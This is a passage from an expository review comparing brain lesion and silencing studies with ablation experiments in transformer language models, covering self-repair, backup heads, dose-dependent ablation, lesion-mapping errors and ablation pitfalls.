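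Relearning and redundancy support different conclusions about whether the lost area was used. An animal that had to relearn a task may have depended entirely on that area before the lesion. If other areas could already support the task, the lost area may have contributed fully, partly or not at all.

### Compensation in the brain

Primates shift their gaze in quick jumps called saccades. The frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that produce these jumps, and electrical stimulation of either one triggers a saccade. As Bell and Bultitude recount, permanently removing one causes only a temporary deficit, whereas removing both causes a lasting one. Someone who removed only the colliculus and tested the animal weeks later could wrongly conclude that saccades don't depend on it. Removing only the frontal eye field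 could lead to the same mistake about that structure.

The lesions suggested that either of two independent pathways is enough to move the eyes. But when researchers later inactivated the colliculus temporarily with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and then stimulated the frontal eye field, the eyes did not move in about half of the cases and landed in abnormally variable places in the rest. Bell and Bultitude propose that the frontal eye field can take over only after the circuit has had time to reorganise. Sudden inactivation might also have disrupted the brainstem circuits that both pathways share, much as silencing Nif disrupted HVC. It is therefore uncertain how much redundancy existed before the lesions.

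The two hemispheres of the mouse brain provide a faster example. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Li and colleagues published in 2016. Mice had to wait briefly before making a movement. During the delay, the activity of neurons in a region at the front of the motor cortex in both hemispheres predicted which movement was coming.

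Li and colleagues briefly silenced this region during the delay. When they silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered once the silencing stopped, but when they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Each side can therefore maintain the plan, and the connection between them lets the intact side restore the other.

The other hemisphere may not be the only region that helps activity recover. *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex* describes disrupting the same region's activity through the cerebellum, which helps to sustain it. The researchers expected that interfering on both sides might prevent recovery, but the activity still came back. They suggest that other parts of the cortex, or the basal ganglia, had retained the information.

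Some compensation takes longer than this but seems too fast for relearning. Rodents shocked in a particular place later fear it. Disabling the hippocampus soon after training removes the memory, but lesioning or drugging the hippocampus a few weeks later has no effect on it. The prevailing theory was that by then the neocortex had taken over, so the memory no longer depended on the hippocampus.

Goshen, Brodsky and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamics of Retrieval Strategies for Remote Memories*, used light to silence CA1, a part of the hippocampus, for a much shorter time than a drug would. The animals temporarily lost the ability to recall an old memory. When the researchers silenced CA1 for about as long as a drug typically acts, the animals could recall the memory without it. Goshen and colleagues conclude that animals normally use the hippocampus to recall old memories but can switch to other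 structures if they have time. On this view, drugs and lesions hid the hippocampus's role for years because they gave the rest of the brain time to compensate.

But Goshen and colleagues also found that CA1 helps engage the anterior cingulate cortex, another area that matters for old memories. Brief silencing may therefore have impaired recall by temporarily disabling the cingulate, which recovered when the silencing continued. Repeating the brief silencing after a prolonged one, as Quintana and colleagues did in the visual cortex, would help separate the two explanations.

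After researchers permanently muted inhibitory HVC neurons in the finches, the birds' original song began to return only after 40 to 70 days. Homeostatic adjustment probably explains much of this recovery. Three other birds recovered similarly even though they had also lost LMAN, an area that young finches need to learn their song, so the adults were evidently not relearning it the way a young bird learns. The birds kept singing throughout, so practice may still have helped.

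Even after the song had recovered, HVC neurons fired less than normal when the birds were resting in the dark, while neurons in RA, the next area in the song pathway, fired more. This may be an example of release. HVC appears to excite inhibitory cells in RA, so when HVC became quieter, those cells may have inhibited other RA cells less. The recordings couldn't distinguish excitatory from inhibitory cells in RA, so this explanation is tentative.

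Quintana and colleagues' mice recovered while their visual cortex was continuously silenced. Relearning is a likely explanation, since the mice kept their gains from one session to the next.

### What a network with frozen weights can do

Homeostatic adjustment and relearning cannot compensate for an ablation during a forward pass, because both would have to change the network's weights, which stay frozen. Any compensation must come from redundancy or release, which training built in before the ablation.

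This removes uncertainty about what happened between the damage and the test, which is a large source of doubt in lesion studies. It doesn't show how much the component contributed to the behaviour.

Compensation can span several forward passes when a model generates text, because each new token becomes part of the next input. A model with an ablated head might generate a wrong word and then correct it. Researchers who score whole answers could therefore see recovery that no single forward pass would show.

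Researchers can also induce relearning deliberately by training the rest of the network further while a component stays ablated. If performance returns, a network without that component can learn the task, but this is weak evidence about whether the original network used it. Researchers can compare the retrained network with a copy that has the same ablation but no further training, so any difference must come from that training. Relearning also changes an animal's brain, but no copy of the brain from the day of the lesion is available for comparison.

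### Direct and total effects

An attention head can help a model reach the right answer by raising the right token's logit directly or by writing information that later components use. A component's direct effect is its effect on the output when later components are held fixed, and its total effect is its effect when they can change in response.

The gap between them is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as

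$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, so the rest of the network has made up for 60% of the loss.

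A researcher can measure this gap with three runs on the same input:

1. Run the intact model and save the output of every later component.
2. Ablate the head, and overwrite each later component's output with the saved one. The logit now changes only by the head's direct effect.
3. Ablate the head again and let the later components respond. The logit now changes by the total effect.

Researchers can also compare the second and third runs to find which later components changed. If they hold the final normalisation fixed, they can skip the second run and calculate the direct effect from the head's output and the model's weights.

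No one can do this exactly in a brain, because the experimenter would need to make every neuron outside the lesion fire just as it would have fired on that trial without the lesion. Silencing a second area, as Li and colleagues did with the other hemisphere, removes that area's response but also everything else it does.

If a head has a large direct effect but almost no total effect, the intact model was using it but could perform the behaviour without it. This inference is reasonable for a head that writes directly towards the output, but works badly for one that acts through other heads. The S-Inhibition Heads in the IOI circuit, for instance, matter mainly because they change where the Name Mover Heads attend, so their direct effect would greatly understate their role.

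### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first saw self-repair in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. When Wang and colleagues ablated the circuit's Name Mover Heads, other heads, which they called Backup Name Mover Heads, began copying the right name. Negative Name Mover Heads, which normally push the right name's logit down, also had less effect after the ablation. The self-repair therefore seemed to combine redundancy among heads with release from suppression.

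McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for something similar in the language model Chinchilla 7B. They gave it factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They expected each ablation to do at least as much harm as losing the layer's direct effect, because it could also disrupt later layers, but for most prompts and layers the ablation did less harm than that.

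In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the right answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, but acknowledge that the comparison is loose because the compensation was only partial. Late MLP layers, which often reduce the logit of the leading answer, also reduced it less. The model was trained without dropout, so networks can develop self-repair even when no parts are removed during training.

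Rushing and Nanda then ablated single heads on text like that used in training. They found self-repair in the later layers of several model families, but it was partial on average and highly irregular. The same head could be almost fully repaired on one token and hardly at all on the next. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, and the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation or follow simple rules.

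One mechanism Rushing and Nanda identified is a form of release. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions. The logit then falls by only 0.3 and self-repair is 0.7, although no part has taken over the head's job. A few neurons often produced much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the final MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, yet a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the tested head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved varied between prompts. In a smaller model, Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

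A less obvious mechanism involves no later head or neuron at all. Before a transformer calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. (This step is called LayerNorm in some models and RMSNorm in others.) If the ablated head was writing in much the same direction as other components, removing its output makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything left in the stream counts for more. When nothing else responds, the logit changes by

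$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S$ is 2% larger than $S'$. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit therefore falls by only 0.21, because the 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

The effect also depends on what value replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the normalisation's scaling amplified the remaining logits in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in that model, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been helping. Rushing and Nanda therefore advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or to hold the normalisation fixed.

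They also offer a more speculative reason for models to have backup heads. The residual stream may hold a rough estimate of the answer that each layer refines. If the head that normally does a job is missing, the stream still carries a signal that the job is undone, and a later head can respond. When they fed Backup Name Mover Heads the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read, the backups started copying names, which supports this idea. These heads also copy names on some ordinary text, so they aren't used only when other heads are missing. But some common types of head, such as those that continue a repeated sequence, don't seem to have backups.

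Partial self-repair may not matter much to researchers who only want to find the main parts of a circuit. A few components usually have far larger effects than the rest and would still stand out if compensation hid half of their contribution. Components near the threshold for inclusion are easier to misclassify, particularly because some are compensated for much more than others.

### Does ablation release a standing opposition?

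A backup that switches on after damage and a component that was always opposing the damaged one can look identical in an ablation study, because the researcher sees only the results with and without the ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu used intermediate ablation strengths to tell them apart. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), they argue that apparent repair is mostly the release of opposition already present in the intact model.

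Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed in only one fact. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect behind the correct answer.

Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a'$ its activation on the twin. The midpoint is $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast is $\Delta = a' - a$. If a researcher replaces the activation with $v$, the dose is

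$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

Suppose a core neuron's activation is 8 on a true statement, 2 on the false twin and 4 on average across the dataset. A dose of 1 leaves the activation at 8, a dose of 0 sets it to 5, the midpoint between the true statement's value and the twin's, and a dose of −1 sets it to 2, the twin's value.

| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false twin |
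|---|---|---|
| Midpoint (5) | 0 | 0 |
| Value from the twin (2 or 8) | −1 | −1 |
| Dataset mean (4) | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| Zero | −1.67 | +1.67 |

Here zero ablation makes the neuron indicate "false" on both statements, more strongly than the false statement itself does, so it does not remove the neuron's signal. Mean ablation comes closer to the midpoint between the two natural activations, but if those are nearly equal, dividing by the small difference between them gives a large dose, up to 5.1 in magnitude in the study's data. With resample ablation and equal numbers of true and false statements, about half of the replacements leave the signal roughly unchanged and half reverse it.

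Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later neurons and other directions contributed at different doses. They set the core to the chosen dose and replaced the later direction's activation with the one it has on the twin, with the core at the same dose there. The contribution $E$ is how much this second change reduces the model's preference for the right verdict. A negative $E$ means that the direction was pushing towards the wrong one. Between the natural value and the twin's value, they found that

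$$E(\lambda) \approx \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" is the contribution at the midpoint and $\gamma$ is the slope. They call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A direction with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on some of the core's signal.

Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 directions that come after the core, and 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven of the other 13 had slopes close to zero, and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The researchers chose the directions because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" or "lie", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold in the rest of the network.

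To test the formula, they fitted lines using doses of 1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at doses of ½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variation in these new results, depending on the model. A curve fitted to the same three doses had about a sixth of the lines' squared error. The relationship is therefore only approximately linear, but smooth enough that a sudden switch is unlikely for most of these directions.

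The weights are separate evidence that the coupling existed before anyone intervened. Directions whose input weights align more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The alignment could not predict whether a direction was a counterweight or a relay. It also correlated about as well with the direction's contribution in the intact model as with the slope, so it is weak evidence for the slope in particular.

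### Brakes and backups

A component with a negative slope works against the core's signal, but it may not have opposed the right answer in the intact model. The fitted lines for two counterweights in Mistral, one of the four models, illustrate the difference.

| Neuron | Natural dose (1) | Midpoint (0) | Twin's value (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 8773, layer 31 | −0.79 | −0.39 | 0.00 |
| Neuron 4907, layer 24 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

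Neuron 8773 opposes the right answer in the intact model and gradually stops as the core's signal weakens. Neuron 4907 does almost nothing in the intact model and starts to help as the signal weakens, which is what most people would expect of a backup. The study classes both as counterweights. It gives good evidence that compensation is gradual and follows from existing connections, but "release of opposition" describes neuron 8773 much better than neuron 4907. If the response is linear, redundancy and release may differ only in the neuron's contribution in the intact model, which is near zero for redundancy and negative for release.

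The same question applies to the study's test of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Ahmad and colleagues used two Name Mover Heads in layer 9 as the core and swapped the names in each sentence to make its twin. Ten heads in later layers, all from the published circuit or closely linked to it, could respond. Seven followed the linear pattern, and all seven were counterweights. Five of these were Backup Name Movers, and their negative slopes do not show whether they were suppressing the right name before the intervention or doing little.

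The clearest brake was head 7 in layer 10, which earlier work had found to suppress whatever token the model was about to predict. Its slope was −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. Two of the remaining heads barely responded. The last one, head 10 in layer 11, had a curved response because the core affected it largely through head 7. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled head 7 along with the core, the curve became nearly straight.

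As a check, they measured 12 heads that the core could not affect, and none had a reliable slope. This control is somewhat fragile, because when they left out the intact model's data, one of the unreachable heads passed the test and two of the reachable ones no longer did. They also found that mean ablation gave the two Name Movers a dose close to zero on average, but pushed one of them outside the natural range on 40% of sentence pairs and the other on 8%. Earlier ablations of these heads probably mixed very different doses.

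Past the twin's value, most responses level off instead of continuing the linear pattern. Apart from IOI, the evidence comes from one true-or-false task with the answer read at a single token, so it may not apply when models write longer answers. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that some components might be unaffected by the core in the intact model and switch on only after an ablation. They have explained much of the apparent self-repair on these tasks, but haven't ruled out genuine emergency backups.

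### How much comes from renormalisation?

Ahmad and colleagues estimate that rescaling by the final normalisation step explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. Rushing and Nanda's earlier estimate was around 30%. The two estimates measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

The first difference is in the interventions. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, which tends to shorten the residual stream vector. Ahmad and colleagues moved the core's activation towards its value on the opposite statement and, at the largest doses, far beyond it. This can preserve or increase the vector's length. Ahmad and colleagues say their limit doesn't apply to studies that delete a component's output.

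The percentages also have different denominators. Rushing and Nanda counted the rescaling of the correct token's whole logit, to which every component contributes. Ahmad and colleagues looked at only one later neuron in each of three models, and compared the rescaling of its contribution with the total change in that contribution. A small rescaling can have little effect on any one neuron and still add up to a noticeable change in the logit.

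Rushing and Nanda's 30% is a rough figure, and they caution against treating it as precise. They describe it in one place as a share of the head's direct effect, after limiting each token's value to between 0 and 100%, and in another as the largest share of self-repair that normalisation explains on average.

For the neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked, the direction of the change is stronger evidence than the percentage. On true statements, one Gemma neuron's contribution went from −1.42 in the intact model to +0.47 when the core had the twin's value. Rescaling multiplies a contribution by a positive number, so it can't change the sign. Renormalisation is therefore a poor explanation for these neurons, but it remains a serious concern for anyone who zeroes a head and measures a logit.

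### Are songbirds an example of self-repair?

Hu and colleagues compare self-repair with Otchy and colleagues' experiments on zebra finches. They argue that in both cases the result of an intervention depends on the target and on how the rest of the system responds. They therefore recommend that researchers state which operation they think a component performs, then predict which later quantities should change and which should stay the same.

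The general point is right, but the two cases lead to opposite errors. Silencing Nif also disrupted HVC, which made Nif look more important than it was. Self-repair makes an ablation's total effect smaller than its direct effect, so the ablated component looks less important than it is.

Rushing and Nanda's formula covers both errors. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by 0.9, self-repair is $-0.9 - (-0.5) = -0.4$. They call negative self-repair downstream breakage, and it is the closer match for Nif.

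The finches' recovery after a permanent lesion is more like self-repair, because the song returned without Nif. But HVC took hours or days to recover, and its neurons probably changed in the process. The mice with one silenced hemisphere, which Hu and colleagues cite for a different point, are a better comparison because their brains compensated within a single delay, using existing connections.

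Downstream breakage and self-repair require different controls. To check for breakage, researchers can try a replacement value that preserves the component's steady output. To check for self-repair, they can freeze the later components or ablate the suspected backup as well. Without such checks, they could explain away almost any result by attributing a small effect to compensation or a large one to breakage.

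Both errors can occur in the same ablation. Rushing and Nanda suspect that, when they ablated a head, about 40% of the neurons in the final layer changed their contributions by small amounts that mostly cancelled out. A total effect equal to the direct effect therefore does not prove that the rest of the network stayed the same.

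## Does the manipulation hit only its target?

Remote disruption and compensation can mislead researchers even when they disable exactly the part they intended. In practice, they often disable too little of it, or disable something else as well.

This problem came up at a medical congress in London in August 1881, during a debate that Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues recount in *A robust role for motor cortex* (2023). The physiologist Friedrich Goltz showed a dog that could still walk and avoid obstacles after large lesions to its cortex, and argued that destroying any one part of the cortex never completely paralyses a muscle. The neurologist David Ferrier showed a monkey that was paralysed on one side after a lesion in the opposite motor cortex. Examiners then removed both brains and found that the dog's lesions were smaller than expected, particularly on the left, while the monkey's lesion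 was confined to the motor cortex.

Ferrier won the argument. Goltz's lesion was incomplete, but his observation was largely right, because dogs keep much of their range of movement even after losing the whole cortex.

### Spared tissue and cut fibres

Slonina and colleagues describe a trade-off that applies to every way of inactivating brain tissue. A small lesion may leave enough of an area to support the behaviour, making the area look less important than it is, while a large one may damage neighbouring areas and make it look more important. For example, researchers had often attributed severe problems in locating sounds to the loss of primary auditory cortex. A later experiment inactivated primary auditory cortex and the neighbouring dorsal zone, separately and then together. Only inactivating both produced deficits as large as those in the earlier studies, which had often silenced the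 dorsal zone by accident.

Fibres of passage cause a different error, because cutting them can disable a function unrelated to the surrounding tissue. The corticospinal tract, for example, runs from the cortex to the spinal cord. Lopes and colleagues describe experiments in which Lawrence and Kuypers cut this tract in monkeys, well below the cortex. The monkeys kept most of their movements but could rarely pinch food out of small holes with their fingers, a loss similar to that caused by removing motor cortex. A surgeon who severed such a tract while removing another structure might therefore wrongly conclude that the structure controlled the fingers.

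Chemical lesions help distinguish these explanations. If surgery abolishes a skill but a toxin that kills the cells in the same place does not, the surgeon probably cut fibres that the skill depended on. But chemicals can spread beyond the target. Slonina and colleagues note that muscimol diffuses further than some other inhibitory drugs. Cooling, another temporary method, can chill blood that then flows to areas outside the target.

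Zeroing an attention head's output in a transformer leaves earlier signals in the residual stream intact, so in this respect it is like a chemical lesion. Overwriting the residual stream is more like surgery, because it replaces everything that all earlier layers have written at that position, including information passing through to much later layers.

### Strokes follow the blood vessels

A blocked artery damages the tissue it supplies, so strokes nearly always destroy certain neighbouring areas together.

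Suppose that damage to either half of area A causes a symptom, and area B plays no part in the symptom but shares A's blood supply. Of 40 patients, 10 have lost B and the front half of A, 10 have lost B and the back half of A, and 20 have damage elsewhere. All 20 patients with the symptom have damage to B, but only 10 have damage at any given point in A. A researcher who tests each point in the brain separately will find that the symptom is most strongly linked to damage in B.

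In the standard method, researchers divide brain scans into small cubes called voxels and test each voxel separately to see whether patients with damage there are more likely to have the symptom. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured how far this method misplaces functions. Nobody knows independently where the functions behind real symptoms are, so the researchers invented symptoms and assigned them to the scans of 581 patients with recent strokes.

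In each simulation, they treated a single voxel as the only place that mattered, and labelled a patient as affected if the stroke had damaged that voxel. They then ran the standard test and measured the distance from the voxel to the centre of the resulting cluster. They repeated this for all 90,469 voxels that at least four strokes had damaged. The average error was 15.7 millimetres, enough to place a function in the wrong lobe.

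The errors also tended to shift locations in the cortex into the white matter beneath, and shifted many others towards the middle cerebral artery and its branches. Adding patients doesn't correct this systematic error, because their strokes follow the same blood vessels. Repeating the study elsewhere would give the same wrong answer and make it look more reliable.

In these simulations the cluster always included the true voxel, so a researcher reporting the whole cluster would not have missed it. Mah and colleagues therefore tried a more realistic version using Brodmann areas, a standard division of the cortex. A patient had a 90% chance of the symptom if the stroke had destroyed at least 20% of the chosen area. The average error was 15.9 millimetres measured from the centre of the cluster and 15.2 millimetres measured from its most significant voxel.

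They also simulated a symptom that follows damage to either of two distant areas, 39 and 44. Researchers had proposed both as locations for spatial neglect, a condition in which patients ignore one side of space. The standard method placed the centre of the damage outside both areas, in the superior temporal gyrus, where another lesion study had located neglect. That study could still be right, but the method would produce the same result if areas 39 and 44 were the ones that mattered.

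Mah and colleagues argue that errors with real symptoms can only be larger, because real symptoms depend less neatly on damage. This doesn't follow, because each error has a direction as well as a size, so an error from another source could partly cancel it.

### The dispute over the remedy

As a remedy, Mah and colleagues proposed considering all the voxels at once. They trained a support vector machine, a machine-learning classifier, to predict from the whole pattern of damage which patients had the simulated symptom. For areas 39 and 44, it correctly identified 80% of affected patients and 97% of unaffected ones, and it gave the most weight to voxels in the two correct areas. They tested only two pairs of areas, and warned that the approach needs hundreds or thousands of patients.

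Karnath and Smith (2014), in *The next step in modern brain lesion analysis*, also favoured multivariate methods, which analyse many locations together, but for a different reason. If a function depends on a network, damage to different parts of that network can cause the same symptom in two patients. When researchers test one voxel at a time, each patient counts as evidence against the part damaged in the other. Karnath, Smith and others had already studied neglect in 140 patients using a multivariate method that divided the brain into large regions.

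Parashkev Nachev, a co-author of the original study, replied in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis* (2014) that the main problem is the distribution of strokes, not of functions, so even mapping a function with a single location requires a multivariate method. He argued that dividing the brain into large regions would only hide the errors inside them. He also rejected the common practice of correcting for lesion size as futile. Strokes that reach the cortex tend to be larger than deeper ones, so the correction would bias the results against the cortex.

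Karnath and his doctoral student Christoph Sperber tested two of these adjustments on 274 patients with strokes in the right hemisphere. In *Improving and validating methods in lesion behaviour mapping* (2018), Sperber points out that Mah and colleagues had not corrected for lesion size and had included voxels damaged in as few as four of their 581 patients. Correcting for size and excluding voxels damaged in fewer than 5% of patients markedly reduced the error. Sperber and Karnath could also predict the errors using only information about which voxels tend to be damaged together. This supports Mah and colleagues' explanation, but not their conclusion that researchers should abandon the standard method. Sperber also found that a multivariate method did not overcome all of the standard method's limitations.

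*Evaluating the granularity and statistical structure of lesions and behaviour* reports errors very similar to those in earlier studies. The errors were smaller when the simulated functional areas followed arterial territories, as expected if blood vessels cause them.

The largest comparison so far partly supports both sides. In *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses*, Moore, Rorden and colleagues (2026) ran 384,780 simulated analyses on scans from 959 patients, using small spheres spread across the brain as targets. Among the analyses that tested each voxel separately and found significant voxels, an average of 96% of those voxels lay outside the target.

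Analyses that used a mild correction for lesion size covered 49% of the target on average, compared with 42% without any correction, and had slightly fewer false positives. Nachev's objection to all such corrections therefore looks too strong. But the more common correction, which uses regression, covered only 44%. Even that small advantage over no correction may be misleading, because the uncorrected group included a cruder statistical test that performed worse overall.

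Excluding rarely damaged voxels did not help. Analyses that included every damaged voxel covered 70% of the target, compared with 33% for those that included only voxels damaged in more than ten patients. This seems to contradict Sperber, but he had noted that excluding voxels makes any target among them impossible to find, and many of the spheres that Moore and colleagues used as targets were in rarely damaged places. The multivariate method matched the target's overall shape and size better, while testing voxels separately was more likely to find at least part of the target.

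No statistical method can recover information about brain regions that strokes rarely damage. In *Lesion locations are associated with cognitive impairment after ischemic stroke*, a study of 522 young adults, damage was too rare to analyse in parts of the brainstem and cerebellum and in areas supplied by the anterior and posterior cerebral arteries.

Neural networks have no equivalent of a shared blood supply, so a researcher can ablate any head alone or together with any other head. An irrelevant component will be damaged every time an important one is only if the researcher chooses to ablate components in fixed groups, such as whole layers.

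### Silencing spreads further than the light

Optogenetic silencing is quick and selective, but the targeted cells are connected to others. *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared eight ways of silencing the cortex of awake mice. Five worked by exciting inhibitory neurons and three by suppressing excitatory neurons directly.

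The researchers first measured how far the light spread by checking how much it bleached fluorescent proteins in the tissue. Blue light fell to half its strength within 0.14 millimetres to the side. Orange light reached a volume 28 times as large as blue light did. Yet silencing spread about equally far with either colour, and much further than the blue light did.

In one experiment, at the lowest light power, excitatory neurons fired less even a millimetre from the centre of the beam, where the light had not activated the inhibitory neurons. Inhibitory neurons in the surrounding tissue often fired less too. If extra local inhibition had quieted this tissue, they should have fired more. Li and colleagues conclude that the silenced neurons had stopped sending excitation to their neighbours. This is much the same process as diaschisis, over about a millimetre.

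They compared the methods at the power that cut firing at the centre by 90%, and measured how far from the centre the effect fell to half its strength. For most methods the distance was over 1 millimetre. It was 0.8 millimetres with a light-sensitive channel called GtACR1, and about 0.5 millimetres when they used a virus to confine the light-sensitive protein to a small patch of cells. A mouse's brain is only about 10 millimetres long, so an experimenter who targets one area can easily silence its neighbour too, and wrongly conclude that the targeted area produces a behaviour that actually depends on the neighbour.

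Using less light narrows the spread but leaves more activity at the centre, a trade-off surgeons also face. Li and colleagues suggest silencing many points around an area, then using the known spread to calculate which tissue was responsible.

The timing is also imprecise. When the light went off, neurons fired more than usual for hundreds of milliseconds. In this rebound, firing was about 10% above normal after half a second of light, and more than 30% above normal after four seconds, even at low power. A mistake an animal makes just after the light goes off could come from too much activity rather than too little. Shorter pulses and a gradual fade-out reduce the rebound. GtACR1 can also make nerve fibres fire briefly when the light comes on, if the light is too strong.

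Better optics have not removed these limits. *Open source laser-scanning photostimulation for neuroscience with Zapit* (Lohse, Gauld and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that steers a laser across a mouse's skull with moving mirrors. In one version of the system, the beam is 0.09 millimetres wide at half its peak intensity. But at powers that clearly affected behaviour, it silenced neurons within a radius of about 1 millimetre, an area several hundred times that of the beam.

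Lohse and colleagues found no change in firing 2 millimetres or more from a 2-milliwatt beam, but they measured this in only one mouse. Rebound was significant at every power above 1 milliwatt. They recommend 1 to 2 milliwatts.

Silencing the touch area with 4 milliwatts of light slightly worsened performance on a purely visual task. The effect was not statistically significant, but the team suspects that light spilled into nearby visual areas. In another experiment, they mapped the cortex by silencing sites half a millimetre apart. Light aimed at neighbouring sites must have silenced much of the same tissue, so the map shows less detail than its spacing suggests.

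### Zeroing the wrong numbers

Ablating a transformer head causes no such spread within its layer and no rebound, but the researcher still has to zero the right values.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a mistake in an existing program for ablating the heads of GPT-2 small. Each of the 12 heads in a layer computes 64 numbers, which can be written $z_j$ for head $j$. The layer joins these into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by an output matrix. If $W_j$ is the part of the matrix that acts on head $j$, then, leaving out a constant, the layer adds

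$$o = \sum_{j=1}^{12} W_j z_j$$

to the residual stream. The result $o$ also has 768 numbers, but each of them can contain a contribution from every head.

Ablating the third head requires setting $z_3$ to zero before the multiplication. The program instead zeroed entries 129 to 192 of $o$. The third head occupied those positions before the multiplication, but afterwards they hold a mixture of all 12 heads' outputs. The program therefore removed a small part of every head's contribution and left most of the third head's in place.

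For example, suppose a layer has two heads that compute 3 and 1, and the matrix turns $(z_1, z_2)$ into $(z_1 + z_2,\ z_1 - z_2)$.

| Intervention | What the layer adds | Equivalent values of the two heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) | 3 and 1 |
| Zero the first head before mixing | (1, −1) | 0 and 1 |
| Zero the first number after mixing | (0, 2) | 1 and −1 |

The mistaken version weakens the first head without removing it, and reverses the second head, which the researcher did not mean to touch.

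Huang compared the two versions on a copying task. The model reads four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should continue with the fourth word. For each of the model's 144 heads, Huang measured how much an ablation reduced the log-probability of the right word. The correlation between the results of the correct and mistaken versions was 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap.

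The mistake is easy to make because software for running transformers makes a layer's final output easy to access. Huang found it in one program and doesn't estimate how many published results it affects.

Even a correct ablation can give a misleading result if the performance score is already near its minimum or maximum. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the simple additions that Huang used for comparison. Damage cannot lower a score of 0%. Near 100%, an ablation can make the model much less confident without changing its answers, because the right word only has to remain more probable than every other word. The average log-probability could still fall on both tasks, from −0.83 on copying (equivalent to a probability of about 44%) and from −7.44 on addition (about 0.06%).

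Huang chose the five most important heads using half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average was 0.03 for randomly chosen heads and 0.05 for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads had as large an effect as the chosen five.

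These controls make it very unlikely that the five heads stood out by chance, but the heads may not be specific to copying. Ablating them also lowered the log-probability of the correct answer to addition problems by about 0.27, two thirds of the effect on copying. The difference between the two tasks was larger than for most random sets of heads ($p = 0.078$), but it was much weaker in a rerun with 500 examples per task ($p = 0.274$). The difference was clear in DistilGPT2. Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the damage may come from removing a steady output that later layers need on any task.

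Huang also reran the whole analysis for GPT-2 small, for the larger set of examples and for DistilGPT2. Each time, the saved results were identical byte for byte, apart from the date and time. These included the effects of the mistaken ablation, which was therefore as repeatable as the correct one. Exact repetition rules out random error, but it can't show that a researcher intervened in the wrong place, just as adding stroke patients can't correct an error caused by the blood vessels.

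This kind of mistake is easy to find in a network. Goltz learned what he had removed from his dog's brain only after the dog died. Before running the experiment, Huang used automatic tests to check that the ablation zeroed the chosen head's 64 numbers and no others, and that removing the ablation restored the original output.

### Several features in one component

An ablation that removes only one neuron or attention head may still remove more than one function. For example, a neuron might respond both to French text and to brackets in computer code. Zeroing it changes only one number but removes both signals. A researcher who tests only French sentences could conclude that it is a French neuron and miss the damage to the model's handling of code. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and attention heads can also have several unrelated roles.

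One reason this happens is that a network can represent more features (properties of the input, such as being in French) than it has neurons. It represents each feature as a direction in activation space instead of with a separate neuron. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so some of them overlap. This causes little interference as long as few features are active at once.

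Suppose that two neurons carry several features, including F along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and G along (1, 0). On some input, F has a strength of 5 and G a strength of 2. The two neurons then have the values

$$5 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) + 2 \times (1,\ 0) = (5,\ 4).$$

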